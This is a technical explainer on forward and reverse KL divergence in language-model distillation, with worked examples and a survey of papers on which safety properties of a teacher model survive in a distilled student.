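# Forward and reverse KL divergence in distillation, and which safety properties of the teacher survive

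## Distillation and the two directions of KL divergence

Distillation trains one policy, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is normally more capable but too expensive to run all the time. With language models, the teacher is usually a large network and the student a smaller one. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) gives inference cost and memory as the reasons to compress a model this way; its smallest student had 77 million parameters, against about 3 billion in the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, adds that small models can run locally where privacy or security matters and are easier to keep updating.

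The teacher can be a network, a search procedure that looks many moves ahead before picking one, or a team of people and model copies who check each other's work. Some plans for building safe AI use distillation repeatedly. People assemble a slow, supervised system that they have reason to trust, train a fast policy to imitate it, and use the fast policy as a component of the next slow system. These plans work only if the fast policy keeps whatever made the slow system trustworthy.

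Suppose a teacher has run a hundred thousand times and has never deleted a file without permission. A perfect copy would have the same habit. A student that is only close to the teacher may or may not have it, depending on which measure of the difference between them training minimized.

### Policies, histories and trajectories

A policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given the history, which is everything that has happened so far. A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and observations in one run. For a language model, the actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), the history is the prompt plus the tokens already written, and the trajectory ends with the last token of the response. An agent that runs commands on a computer also receives observations between its actions, such as the output of each command.

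Write P for the teacher, Q for the student, h for the history before a given step, a for the action taken there and o for the observation that follows. The probability of a trajectory under the teacher is a product over steps:

P(trajectory) = ∏ P(a | h) × Env(o | h, a)

*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) sets up the problem in essentially this form. Env stands for the environment's randomness. The environment's factors are the same whichever policy is acting, so they cancel in the ratio of Q to P. That ratio is how much more likely the student is than the teacher to produce a given run, and it therefore depends only on the two policies' choices.

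The support of a policy is the set of actions, or of whole trajectories, to which it gives probability above zero. After a given history, the teacher never takes an action outside its support. Strictly speaking, a language model has no such actions, because its last layer, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities that are all positive, though some are tiny. Exact zeros come from other sources, such as a search procedure that discards illegal moves, a filter that blocks a command, or a sampling rule that drops the least likely tokens before drawing one.

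### Forward KL, reverse KL and total variation on one example

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between two distributions as an average log ratio. It has two directions, which differ in the distribution that supplies the average and in which way up the ratio stands:

Forward KL: KL(P||Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

Reverse KL: KL(Q||P) = Σ Q(a) ln [Q(a) / P(a)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Both directions of the divergence are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. By convention, an action adds nothing if the averaging distribution gives it probability zero. If the averaging distribution gives an action positive probability and the other gives it zero, the divergence is infinite.

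Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. For a finite set of actions it equals half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|. It is the same in both directions and lies between 0 and 1.

Take an assistant whose user wants more space on a disk. At this history it can archive the old files, ask the user for confirmation, or delete the files. The teacher archives with probability 0.6, asks with probability 0.4 and never deletes. One student has learned 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10, so it deletes one time in ten. Its three scores are:

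- Forward KL: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.54) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.36) + 0 = ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 nats.
- Reverse KL: 0.54 ln(0.54/0.6) + 0.36 ln(0.36/0.4) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0), which is infinite because of the last term.
- Total variation: ½ (0.06 + 0.04 + 0.10) = 0.10, exactly the difference in the probability of deletion.

Another student always archives. It never does anything the teacher would not do, but it also never asks. Its forward KL is infinite because it assigns zero probability to asking, which the teacher sometimes does. Its reverse KL is only ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.511 nats.

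| Student | Archive / ask / delete | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes sometimes | 0.54 / 0.36 / 0.10 | 0.105 | infinite | 0.10 |
| Always archives | 1 / 0 / 0 | infinite | 0.511 | 0.40 |

Because of this asymmetry, forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking. Under forward KL, the student must leave some probability on everything the teacher does, while under reverse KL it may settle on only part of it. Which student is safer depends on which behavior matters. If the danger is deletion, reverse KL ranks the students correctly and both other measures rank them incorrectly. If the safeguard is the question to the user, the student that always archives has lost it entirely, yet its reverse KL is only half a nat.

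The infinities also depend on probabilities of exactly zero, which a softmax with finite logits never assigns. If the teacher gives deletion a probability of one in a million, the reverse KL of the student that sometimes deletes is about 1.06 nats. At one in a trillion, it is about 2.44. Each further tenfold drop in the teacher's probability adds only 0.23 nats, because the reverse KL depends on the logarithm of that probability, multiplied by the student's own 0.10 probability of deleting. Forward KL stays near 0.105 nats throughout.

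### Why maximum likelihood is forward KL

Most language models learn by next-token prediction. The training program shows the model a text, reads off the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, and adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. The loss for one token is −ln Q(a | h), and its average over actions drawn from P is the cross-entropy. Splitting the logarithm in forward KL gives

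KL(P||Q) = −Σ P(a) ln Q(a) − [−Σ P(a) ln P(a)]

The left-hand sum is the cross-entropy. The bracket is the teacher's entropy, which measures how varied the teacher's choices are. The entropy doesn't depend on Q, so training can change only the cross-entropy, and lowering that lowers forward KL by the same amount. In the example, the student that sometimes deletes has a cross-entropy of 0.778 nats. Subtracting the teacher's entropy of 0.673 nats gives the forward KL of 0.105 nats found above.

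The same holds for whole responses. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the next-token losses over a teacher-written response add up to −ln Q(response), and the same split applies. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* that, at a fixed history, the gradient of forward KL equals the gradient of cross-entropy against the teacher's distribution. Fine-tuning on tokens sampled from the teacher gives a noisier estimate of the same gradient. In *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) extend this interpretation to pretraining, where the implicit teacher is whatever distribution produced the text.

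With a finite data set, maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL from the sample, not from the teacher, and a sample cannot show that the teacher never takes an action. If a teacher deletes files once in ten thousand decisions on average, a sample of a thousand decisions has about a 90% chance of containing no deletions. When no teacher sample contains a deletion, the loss never evaluates the student's probability of deleting. That probability, 0.10, affects the loss only by reducing the probabilities of archiving and asking, which adds ln(1/0.9).

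### What the teacher must supply

Forward KL can be minimized using only samples from the teacher, so it works with human experts, who cannot state their probabilities, and with commercial models that return only text. According to *ADWIN* (2026), the full output distribution of a large teacher is often too resource-intensive or infeasible to obtain, so practitioners fine-tune on the teacher's texts instead.

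Reverse KL averages over the student's actions, and the quantity it averages contains P(a | h) for those actions. Somebody has to look up how likely the teacher was to do what the student just did. Samples alone do not contain that number, and Zucchet and Linderman point out that a teacher known only through samples therefore rules reverse KL out. A language model whose probabilities are open to inspection can provide them cheaply. In the recipe from Thinking Machines, the student writes a response, the teacher processes the finished text in a single forward pass and returns its log-probability for each token, and a reinforcement-learning update treats

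ln P(a | h) − ln Q(a | h)

as the reward for that token. With the one-in-a-million teacher, the student that deletes sometimes receives a reward of about −11.5 each time it samples a deletion and about +0.1 each time it archives or asks. Forward KL gives no comparable signal on the act itself.

Treating the log ratio as a reward is necessary. If a program samples a token from the student and differentiates the log ratio at that token, the gradient averages to zero, as Zucchet and Linderman show, because the calculation leaves out the effect of the student's distribution on which token is sampled. Multiplying the log ratio by the gradient of ln Q(a | h) corrects this. When the full distributions of both models are available, a program can instead sum over the whole vocabulary and avoid sampling noise.

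Liu and colleagues prove that reverse KL can be estimated without student-generated data. One can rewrite the student's average as an average over teacher trajectories, each weighted by Q/P, provided that the teacher's probabilities come with them. This estimate can fail when the student does something the teacher never does. In the example, teacher samples contain only archiving and asking, each with weight 0.9, so the naive estimate is 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ −0.095 nats, which is negative even though the true divergence is infinite. The guarantee that Liu and colleagues give for this kind of data therefore assumes a cap on how many times more likely than the teacher any student may make a trajectory, which excludes a student that deletes where its teacher never would. Someone making a safety argument would have to establish that assumption separately, and doing so would take most of the effort.

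Under that cap, their comparison can favour the teacher's data when the teacher reveals only the probability of the action taken. Learning from student trajectories can then require far more runs than learning from teacher trajectories, because the teacher's own actions show what it prefers, while its probability for the student's action may not.

### Whose histories, and which divergence

So far the history has been fixed. Over a full run, training must also settle which histories to compare the two policies on. A general distillation loss is

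Loss = average, over histories h from some source, of D(P(· | h), Q(· | h))

where D is forward KL, reverse KL or another divergence between the two next-action distributions. If the histories come from the teacher's runs, the method is off-policy distillation. If they come from the student's own runs, it is on-policy distillation. The source of the histories determines where the comparison takes place, and D determines how a difference counts once one is there. When a program computes D over the whole vocabulary, either choice is compatible with either of the other.

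| | Forward KL at each step | Reverse KL at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's histories (off-policy) | Supervised fine-tuning on teacher outputs | No established method for language models |
| Student's histories (on-policy) | Generalized knowledge distillation (GKD) with forward KL | On-policy distillation in the Thinking Machines recipe |

GKD, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, covers more than one cell of the grid because it lets the user choose both the divergence and the fraction of outputs that come from the student. They describe two earlier methods as cases where half the outputs come from the student: ImitKD, which uses forward KL, and f-distill, which uses total variation. Zhao and colleagues, who draw the same grid, liken reverse KL on teacher histories to offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour. They also write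 that neither this combination nor forward KL on student histories has been studied systematically, which seems to slightly undervalue the 2023 experiments with GKD.

The choice of KL direction and the choice of whose histories to train on are often treated as one because the KL divergence between whole trajectories splits into per-step divergences averaged over the histories of whichever distribution comes first. Forward KL over trajectories therefore uses the teacher's histories, and reverse KL uses the student's. Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, build their theory on these pairs. In practice, though, training code normally treats the student's sampled histories as fixed data, which ignores how changing the student changes the histories it will reach next. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*,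 note that the update is then generally not the gradient of reverse KL over whole responses. Zucchet and Linderman also report that one 2026 paper on self-distillation describes its loss as reverse KL while its code computes forward KL.

Experiments that vary the KL direction and the source of the histories separately show that each affects the results, but they disagree about which setting is best. Piskorz and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students from 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. Forward KL reached 71 to 73 per cent accuracy whichever model wrote the histories and at both learning rates, while reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72 per cent. Zhao and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen student on mathematics and found that reverse KL beat forward KL by 2.45 points on average, and student histories beat teacher histories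 by 1.80. Their learning rate was at least twenty times lower, which may explain part of the disagreement, since Piskorz and colleagues found reverse KL much more sensitive to learning rate than forward KL. Accuracy on exam questions is also a poor proxy for the probability of a rare forbidden act.

The disk example shows more clearly how the choice of KL direction differs from the choice of whose histories to train on. Before either policy has acted, the history is the same in both rows of the grid, so switching from teacher histories to student histories does not change the penalty at that step. For a student that deletes the files one time in ten, forward KL is still 0.105 nats and reverse KL is still infinite. The two kinds of history differ one step later. Off-policy training contains no history in which the files are already gone, because the teacher never deletes them, so the student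 is not trained on what to do next. On-policy training does contain such histories, but it needs a teacher that can respond to any history, which a recording of past behaviour cannot do. A language model can supply probabilities there as readily as anywhere else, but its hundred thousand clean runs never included that situation, so they are not evidence that those probabilities are a good guide.

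## What each objective does to a student that cannot match its teacher

The disk example compared two given students, whereas training searches for the student with the lowest score. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters when no setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher exactly, as is usually the case when a small model imitates a large one.

### An obstacle with two ways round it

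A vehicle approaches an obstacle in the middle of a road. Let x be its sideways position, in metres from the centre, when it reaches the obstacle. The teacher passes on the left and right equally often, so x follows an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The vehicle hits the obstacle if x is between −0.5 and 0.5, which happens with probability 0.135%.

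The student can represent only one normal distribution, with mean m and standard deviation s. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong, Wei and Huang, 2024), an early argument for reverse KL in language-model distillation, uses a three-peaked version of this example.

Leaving out the teacher's entropy, which is fixed, the forward KL loss is

½ ln(2πs²) + E[(x − m)²] / (2s²)

where E averages over the teacher's positions. Whatever s is, the best m is the teacher's mean, 0. The best s² is then the teacher's variance, which is 0.25 from the spread on each side plus 4 because each side lies 2 metres from the mean. That makes 4.25, a standard deviation of about 2.06, and 19.2% of the student's probability lands on the obstacle. The student's single most likely position is dead centre.

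Suppose a student trained with reverse KL copies the right-hand curve and ignores the left. The teacher's density is everywhere at least half that curve's density, so the student's density is never more than twice the teacher's, and the reverse KL, which is the average log ratio of the two, can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The slight overlap of the two curves lowers it by about 0.0001, and adjusting m and s barely reduces it further. The best student centred on the obstacle has a reverse KL of 1.87. Copying the left-hand curve works equally well, so which curve the student copies depends on where training starts.

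| Student | Hits the obstacle | Passes on the left | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward optimum (mean 0, variance 4.25) | 19.2% | 40.4% | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| Reverse optimum (mean 2, variance 0.25) | 0.135% | 0.00003% | 15.3 | 0.69 |

More data would not help the forward student, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. A safer teacher would help little. If the teacher aims for −4 and +4 instead, its collision rate falls to about one in a trillion, but the forward student still hits the obstacle 9.9% of the time. A student that can represent two curves would recover the teacher under either objective.

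The student trained with reverse KL avoids the obstacle as reliably as its teacher, but it has lost half of what the teacher does. The penalty for losing that half is ln 2 nats, and it would be the same if that half contained a safeguard.

### Forward KL makes the student more random than the teacher

The wide steering student is a case of a general result. Zucchet and Linderman prove that at an optimum of forward KL

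average entropy of the student = average entropy of the teacher + remaining forward KL

The proof uses one adjustment that standard language models can make. The last layer gives each token a score, called a logit, and scaling that layer's weights multiplies every logit by the same factor. Write z(a) for the logits at one history. Then ln Q(a) = z(a) − ln Z, where Z is the sum of exp z(a) over all tokens. If the logits grow by a factor of 1 + ε, the cross-entropy at that history becomes

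−(1 + ε) Σ P(a) z(a) + ln Σ exp[(1 + ε) z(a)]

and its slope at ε = 0 is Σ Q(a) z(a) − Σ P(a) z(a). At an optimum the slope of the average loss is zero in every direction the weights can move, so these two sums are equal once averaged over histories. Because ln Z is the same for every token, it cancels from the difference, and ln Q(a) can take the place of z(a). On average over histories, then,

−Σ Q(a) ln Q(a) = −Σ P(a) ln Q(a)

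The left side is the student's entropy. The right side is its cross-entropy against the teacher, which equals the teacher's entropy plus the forward KL.

In the steering example, changing the student's width serves the same purpose as scaling the logits. Positions are continuous, so entropy is an integral instead of a sum. The student's entropy is ½ ln(2πe × 4.25) ≈ 2.142 nats, and the teacher's is about 1.419 nats. The difference is 0.72 nats, the same as the forward KL in the table.

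The identity holds on average over the histories used in training, so at a particular history the student may be less random than the teacher, unless the model can scale its logits there without affecting other histories. The identity determines how much randomness training adds, but not which actions become more likely. For example, a student that asks for confirmation a little too often can have the same excess entropy as one that sometimes deletes files.

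Nobody knows the teacher's probabilities for pretrained models, but the identity can still be tested. It implies that a converged model's entropy should equal its training loss, and the model's outputs on the training data are enough to compute both. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on OLMo 2, a family of open models with public training data, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two quantities matched closely, even though developers normally stop such runs before full convergence. They also matched in eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models had lower losses and correspondingly lower entropy.

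After supervised fine-tuning, the match held on the fine-tuning data but no longer held on the pretraining data. So a fine-tuned model's entropy on the texts it was last trained on doesn't reliably predict its entropy elsewhere. Fine-tuning also lowered entropy overall. This is consistent with the theorem, because the inflation is relative to the current teacher and the fine-tuning texts vary less.

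Zucchet and Linderman infer that pretrained models tend to leak probability outside the support of their data rather than become overconfident. The measurements are good evidence against overconfidence on average but weaker evidence for leakage, since a model can also gain entropy by spreading probability more evenly over outputs that the data does contain.

### Separating the divergence from the sampling

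On-policy distillation with reverse KL tends to produce students with low entropy, and either the on-policy sampling or the reverse KL could be the cause. Zucchet and Linderman distilled Qwen3 teachers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters into a 0.6-billion-parameter student on mathematics problems. Across twelve runs, they separately varied the KL direction and whether the teacher or the student generated the histories.

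Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and for both sources of histories. Training on the student's own histories raised entropy slightly compared with training on the teacher's, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore comes from reverse KL. Each configuration had only one run, but the ordering was the same throughout. All twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3% on a standard mathematics test, against 42.9% before distillation, and these gains are too small to provide much evidence about which objective teaches best.

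These runs computed the divergence over the whole vocabulary. To save memory, many implementations compare only the k most likely tokens. Zucchet and Linderman find that this shortcut changes the student's entropy, and that the effect depends partly on whether the k tokens are the teacher's most likely tokens or the student's. It also depends on whether the remaining probability is discarded and both distributions rescaled to sum to one, or kept as a single extra category, a "tail bucket". In their small simulated language model, when the tokens were the student's top k, rescaling left entropy roughly independent of k early in training, while the tail bucket raised entropy as k shrank. When they were the teacher's top k, the early pattern reversed.

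Rescaling can also remove a rare forbidden act from the comparison, which is a worse problem than shifting entropy. The disk assistant archives, asks and deletes with probabilities 0.54, 0.36 and 0.10. If it is compared with its teacher on the top two actions only, its rescaled probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the same as the teacher's. Both divergences are then zero, so minimizing either one would not correct a student that deletes files one time in ten. Adding a tail bucket for the remaining actions restores the original scores, because the student's tail is 0.10 and the teacher's is 0.

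### How far the labels hold for language models

Given a history, a language model outputs a softmax distribution over tokens, which can take any shape, including two peaks with a gap between them. *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao et al., 2024) therefore argues that the usual account doesn't transfer to language models. According to the paper, mode-seeking and mean-seeking (its term for the forward tendency) depend on a student with a single peak and on continuous distributions, and neither condition holds for language models.

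Their proof compares the slope of each loss with respect to the logit of an action a:

- Forward KL: Q(a) − P(a)
- Reverse KL: Q(a) × [ln(Q(a)/P(a)) − KL(Q||P)]

For both objectives, the slopes are all zero only when Q equals P. In the reverse case, this is because the slopes are all zero only when ln(Q(a)/P(a)) is the same for every action, and both sets of probabilities sum to one. In toy simulations, students trained with either loss matched the teacher after 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Before that, forward KL fitted the teacher's likely tokens sooner, while reverse KL fitted its unlikely tokens sooner.

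Reverse KL has the right optimum but can approach it very slowly. Suppose a student archives almost always and asks with probability one in a million, where the teacher asks with probability 0.4. The forward slope on the logit for asking is −0.4, which pulls the logit up strongly. The reverse slope is about −0.000013, some 30,000 times weaker, because it is multiplied by the student's own tiny probability. If the student instead deletes one time in ten and the teacher one time in a million, reverse KL has the stronger slope on deleting, at about 1.05 against 0.10 for forward KL. *ToDi*, by Jung, Yoon and colleagues, also finds in its own gradient analysis that forward KL raises tokens the student underrates and reverse KL suppresses those it overrates.

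Zucchet and Linderman likewise show that the two losses have the same gradient to first order near the shared optimum. "Near" means that the ratio of student to teacher probability is close to 1 for every token, which a small average KL doesn't guarantee. A student can match its teacher on nearly everything and still be a thousand times more likely than the teacher to take some very rare action, and on that action the two losses still behave differently.

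The convergence argument also assumes that the student can set its logits for one history without affecting the others. A real student uses the same weights for every history and may be unable to fit them all. The simulated language model of Zucchet and Linderman has this limit, because each history is a fixed random vector and one shared matrix turns all the vectors into logits over 64 tokens. With few histories, forward and reverse KL produce nearly identical students, as Wu and colleagues would predict. With more histories, the student trained with forward KL ends with higher entropy than the teacher and the one trained with reverse KL ends with lower entropy, as the labels suggest. With even more histories, or with a teacher that spreads its probability over many tokens, the reverse-KL student's entropy also rises above the teacher's.

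To see why, split reverse KL into two parts:

KL(Q||P) = −Σ Q(a) ln P(a) − entropy of Q

Reverse KL is the cross-entropy of the student relative to the teacher, minus the student's entropy. Minimising the cross-entropy term concentrates the student on the tokens the teacher rates most probable, while the entropy term favours spreading probability across tokens. When the teacher gives tokens nearly equal probability, the cross-entropy term hardly varies and the entropy term dominates.

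Too many histories can have a similar effect even if the teacher is decisive at each one. Suppose a student cannot tell two roads apart. On one, the teacher steers right with probability 0.998 and goes straight or left with probability 0.001 each. On the other, left and right change places. The student must use one distribution for both:

| Student | Left | Right | Straight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
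| Forward optimum | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.70 |
| Reverse optimum | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.016 | 0.76 |

The forward optimum is the plain average of the teacher's two distributions. The reverse optimum is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. With it, the student goes straight about one time in 64, while the teacher does so one time in a thousand on either road. Reverse KL penalises left and right heavily because the teacher almost never turns left on one road and almost never turns right on the other. Going straight is unlikely on both roads but never that unlikely, so it becomes the compromise. As the teacher's probability of turning the wrong way shrinks towards zero, the reverse student goes straight more often, and in the limit it always does.

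So reverse KL protects against the obstacle in the one-history example but can steer towards it in this one. In experiments with real language models, Zucchet and Linderman found no entropy inflation on average under reverse KL, though they expect it at some histories. The labels describe a common tendency, so anyone making a safety argument would need to know which histories the student confuses.

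### Benchmark comparisons

Comparisons of the two directions disagree partly because the measure of success can favour one of them. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), for example, compares them by distilling a model with 1.82 billion parameters into one with 546 million. The forward student's cross-entropy on real text was 2.42 nats per token and the reverse student's was 2.70, so the reverse student gave the actual next token about 24% less probability, taking the geometric average. The paper recommends forward KL. But cross-entropy on the data equals forward KL from the data plus a constant, so a student trained by forward KL from a teacher fitted to similar data is optimizing almost the same quantity that the test measures. Reverse KL lets a student give very little probability to some of what people write, which raises its cross-entropy on real text.

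The two objectives differ less in scores on generated answers. Wu and colleagues distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into a 120-million-parameter one, and a 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA into the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA. They scored the students' answers by word overlap with reference answers. On one set of instructions, forward KL led by 23.5 to 22.6 with GPT-2, while reverse KL led by 24.0 to 22.2 with TinyLLaMA.

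The training temperature can also affect which objective works better. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before the softmax evens out the probabilities. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation*, find that on instruction-following tests, reverse KL does better at temperature 1 and forward KL does better at higher temperatures, because higher temperatures give forward KL more information about the less likely tokens. At temperature 2, the disk teacher's probability of deletion rises from one in a million to about seven in ten thousand, so temperature also changes how much weight training gives to acts that the teacher avoids.

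### What reverse KL costs in diversity

The reverse student abandons one side of the road, and measurements on language models show a similar narrowing. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, distilled an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into a 1.7-billion-parameter student with the standard on-policy reverse-KL recipe. On competition mathematics problems, 18.5% of the teacher's tokens came at points where its entropy was 1.0 or more, compared with 6.8% of the student's. Several continuations are often reasonable at such points.

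Their toy experiment suggests that unstable training adds to the loss. The student was limited to its ten most likely options out of 80 and learned from a log-ratio reward on one sampled option at a time. Its top choice changed about 7 times during training when the teacher was confident, compared with about 84 times when the teacher spread its probability widely. In the second case, the student's set of ten never settled.

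A student can lose diversity without its average accuracy falling. Zhao and colleagues report that reverse KL's higher average accuracy did not reliably raise the chance that at least one of several attempts was correct. When they trained on responses of up to 4,096 tokens, reverse KL drove entropy close to zero and the students stopped finishing their answers. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher and student histories, answers on one benchmark averaged 8,189 tokens, close to the 8,192 limit, against 2,031 for forward KL. The reverse-KL student had too little variety left for further reinforcement learning to improve it, and its accuracy fell from about 45% to 36%, while the forward-KL student's rose from about 40% to 45%.

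The loss of variety can compound when each student helps to make the next teacher. In self-distillation, the teacher is the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a successful answer. Zucchet and Linderman trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 this way on chemistry questions. The extra information already makes the teacher less varied, reverse KL makes the student less varied again, and the next teacher starts from that student. Entropy collapsed under reverse KL. Under a more balanced divergence, it collapsed when the teacher was always the latest student, but not when the teacher averaged over recent versions of the student. A small Qwen3 model trained on arithmetic problems behaved similarly. The same compounding may occur in plans that alternate between distilling a policy and building the next teacher out of it, although people and search procedures in the loop could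 restore some of the variety.

### Mixed objectives

Each direction fails in its own way, so one remedy is to combine them. Zhao and colleagues take a weighted sum of forward and reverse KL at each history. In their long training runs, a mixture weighted mostly toward forward KL kept most of reverse KL's accuracy and stopped the runaway output lengths, while balanced mixtures still produced them.

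The generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Agarwal and colleagues offer in GKD, combines the directions differently. It compares both models with a blend of the two, M = λP + (1 − λ)Q:

λ KL(P||M) + (1 − λ) KL(Q||M)

After rescaling, it approaches forward KL as λ goes to 0 and reverse KL as λ goes to 1. In between it is always finite, because M gives some probability to everything that either model does. That makes training smoother, but it removes the infinite penalty that made reverse KL attractive for safety. At λ = 0.5, the disk student that deletes one time in ten scores 0.036, which is better than the 0.164 scored by the student that always archives. The student that deletes still scores better at λ = 0.99. But a weighted sum of the two KL divergences is infinite for both students when the teacher's zeros are exact, because it keeps both penalties.

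Intermediate values of λ do not always behave like averages of the endpoints. In the simulated language model of Zucchet and Linderman, entropy falls smoothly as λ increases early in training, but at convergence it drops abruptly between nearby values of λ.

The method proposed by Jin and colleagues applies reverse KL at every history and adds forward KL only where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. It aims to make the student match the teacher closely where entropy is low and preserve the teacher's alternatives where entropy is high. The forward term rescales the probabilities of the teacher's 16 most likely tokens but not the student's, so any probability the student gives to other tokens still raises the loss. Compared with plain on-policy reverse KL, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 1.4 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter student, 2.4 for 1.7 billion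 and 5.1 for 4 billion, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The students also retained more of the teacher's high-entropy tokens.

The evidence for the switching rule itself is weaker. Adding forward KL at every token came close to the selective version on several tests and beat it on one, solving 20.0% of the problems at least once, compared with 16.7%, a difference of one problem out of 30. The rule also does not protect a safeguard that the teacher applies rarely, because it adds forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain. A teacher that asks for confirmation 2% of the time and otherwise proceeds has an entropy of about 0.1, far below the threshold, so the method would use plain reverse KL there.

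Other proposals use different signals to balance forward and reverse KL. Wu and colleagues give forward KL more weight when the student fits the teacher's likely tokens badly, and reverse KL more weight when it fits the unlikely ones badly. This scored better than an even mixture. Jung and colleagues set the mixture separately for each token. *ABKD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces both directions with a two-parameter family of divergences.

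### What developers use

Developers of large models use both directions. Zhao and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 (2025) among the systems that distil by fine-tuning on teacher-written reasoning, which is sampled forward KL. They say Qwen3 (2025), MiMo (2026) and GLM-5 (2026) use on-policy distillation.

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate expert models by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merging more than ten of them into one student. The student learns by minimising a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences on text that it writes. DeepSeek computes each divergence over the full vocabulary because this gives more stable gradients than scoring only the sampled token. This takes substantial computing resources, and other teams often use an approximation. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026),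 the training library verl offers forward KL on the teacher's top k tokens or reverse KL estimated from sampled tokens.

When reverse KL is used to merge two equally weighted teachers that score the same history, the best student takes the geometric mean of their distributions, as in the two-roads example. An action that either teacher never takes therefore disappears from the student. This helps if the action is deleting files, but safeguards can disappear the same way. If one teacher asks for confirmation 40% of the time and the other 0.01% of the time, and both otherwise archive, the merged student asks about 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% under forward KL.

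## Safety properties that are probabilities of events in a trajectory

Some safety properties are probabilities of events in a single trajectory, such as a student deleting files without permission or a vehicle hitting an obstacle. A small divergence between the teacher's and student's policies can keep the probability of such an event similar under both. Many other safety requirements are not probabilities of this kind, and a student can fail them even when both KL divergences and the total variation are small.

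### Events and limits on their probability

An event is a set of trajectories. Let B be the set of all runs in which the assistant deletes a file without permission. Its probability under the student is the total probability of those runs:

Q(B) = Σ Q(trajectory), summed over the trajectories in B

The simplest safety property sets a limit δ on that total:

Q(B) ≤ δ

B is then a bad event. For a safeguard that should occur, such as asking for confirmation, let G be the set of runs in which it occurs. G is a required event, and the property is Q(G) ≥ 1 − δ. Equivalently, the runs outside G form a bad event with probability at most δ.

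Q(B) depends on the student, the distribution of prompts, how the environment responds and how long a run lasts. A student that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting a file at each step, regardless of earlier steps, will delete at least one file in about 1% of 100-step runs and about 63% of 10,000-step runs.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven ways of writing a safety constraint for a policy that learns from rewards. Three of them require safety with probability 1, so δ, the allowed probability of a violation, is 0. A language model's softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so if the constraint forbids a sequence of tokens, either a filter has to block that sequence or δ has to be above zero.

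### Four requirements of this form

The plainest requirement is that the student never takes a forbidden action. B contains every trajectory in which that action occurs at any step.

A safety requirement can also cover a whole run, such as requiring that the student not reach a forbidden state within T steps. The environment then contributes to the risk, since a vehicle can steer exactly as its teacher would and still slide on ice into an obstacle. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) require a robot to stay within a set of safe states for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. Their training method handles such constraints along with limits on average cost, and it produced controllers that worked on a humanoid robot and a small drone. They acknowledge that the practical version did not satisfy all the assumptions of their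 theory.

Some requirements concern order, for example that confirmation must come before an irreversible act. B then contains the runs in which such an act occurs without earlier confirmation. Developers can also enforce such rules from outside the model. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system that translates a developer's ordering rules into logic and prevents the model from generating actions that break them. The paper reports 100% conformance on its benchmarks. The software around the model provides this guarantee, so it would hold even for a student that had learned nothing about confirmation from its teacher.

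The disk student that always archives also never violates this ordering rule, because it never takes an action that needs confirmation. If asking the user is itself the safeguard, the designer has to specify it separately as a required event.

A limit on expected cost fits too, provided that the cost has a maximum. Let c be the cost of a run, between 0 and C. Its average is

E[c] = ∫ Q(c > x) dx, for x from 0 to C

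which adds up the probabilities of the events "the cost exceeds x". If the cost is the number of files deleted, counted up to ten, the average is the probability of at least one deletion plus the probability of at least two, and so on up to ten.

A limit on average cost differs from a limit on the probability of an accident. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to it, so keeping the expected number below 0.01 also keeps the probability below 0.01. But a low probability doesn't guarantee a low expected number. A policy that enters the unsafe state in 1% of runs and stays for 100 steps averages one visit per run, counting each step there as a visit. The two quantities are equal if the state can occur only once in a run, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this by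 assigning a cost only on entry.

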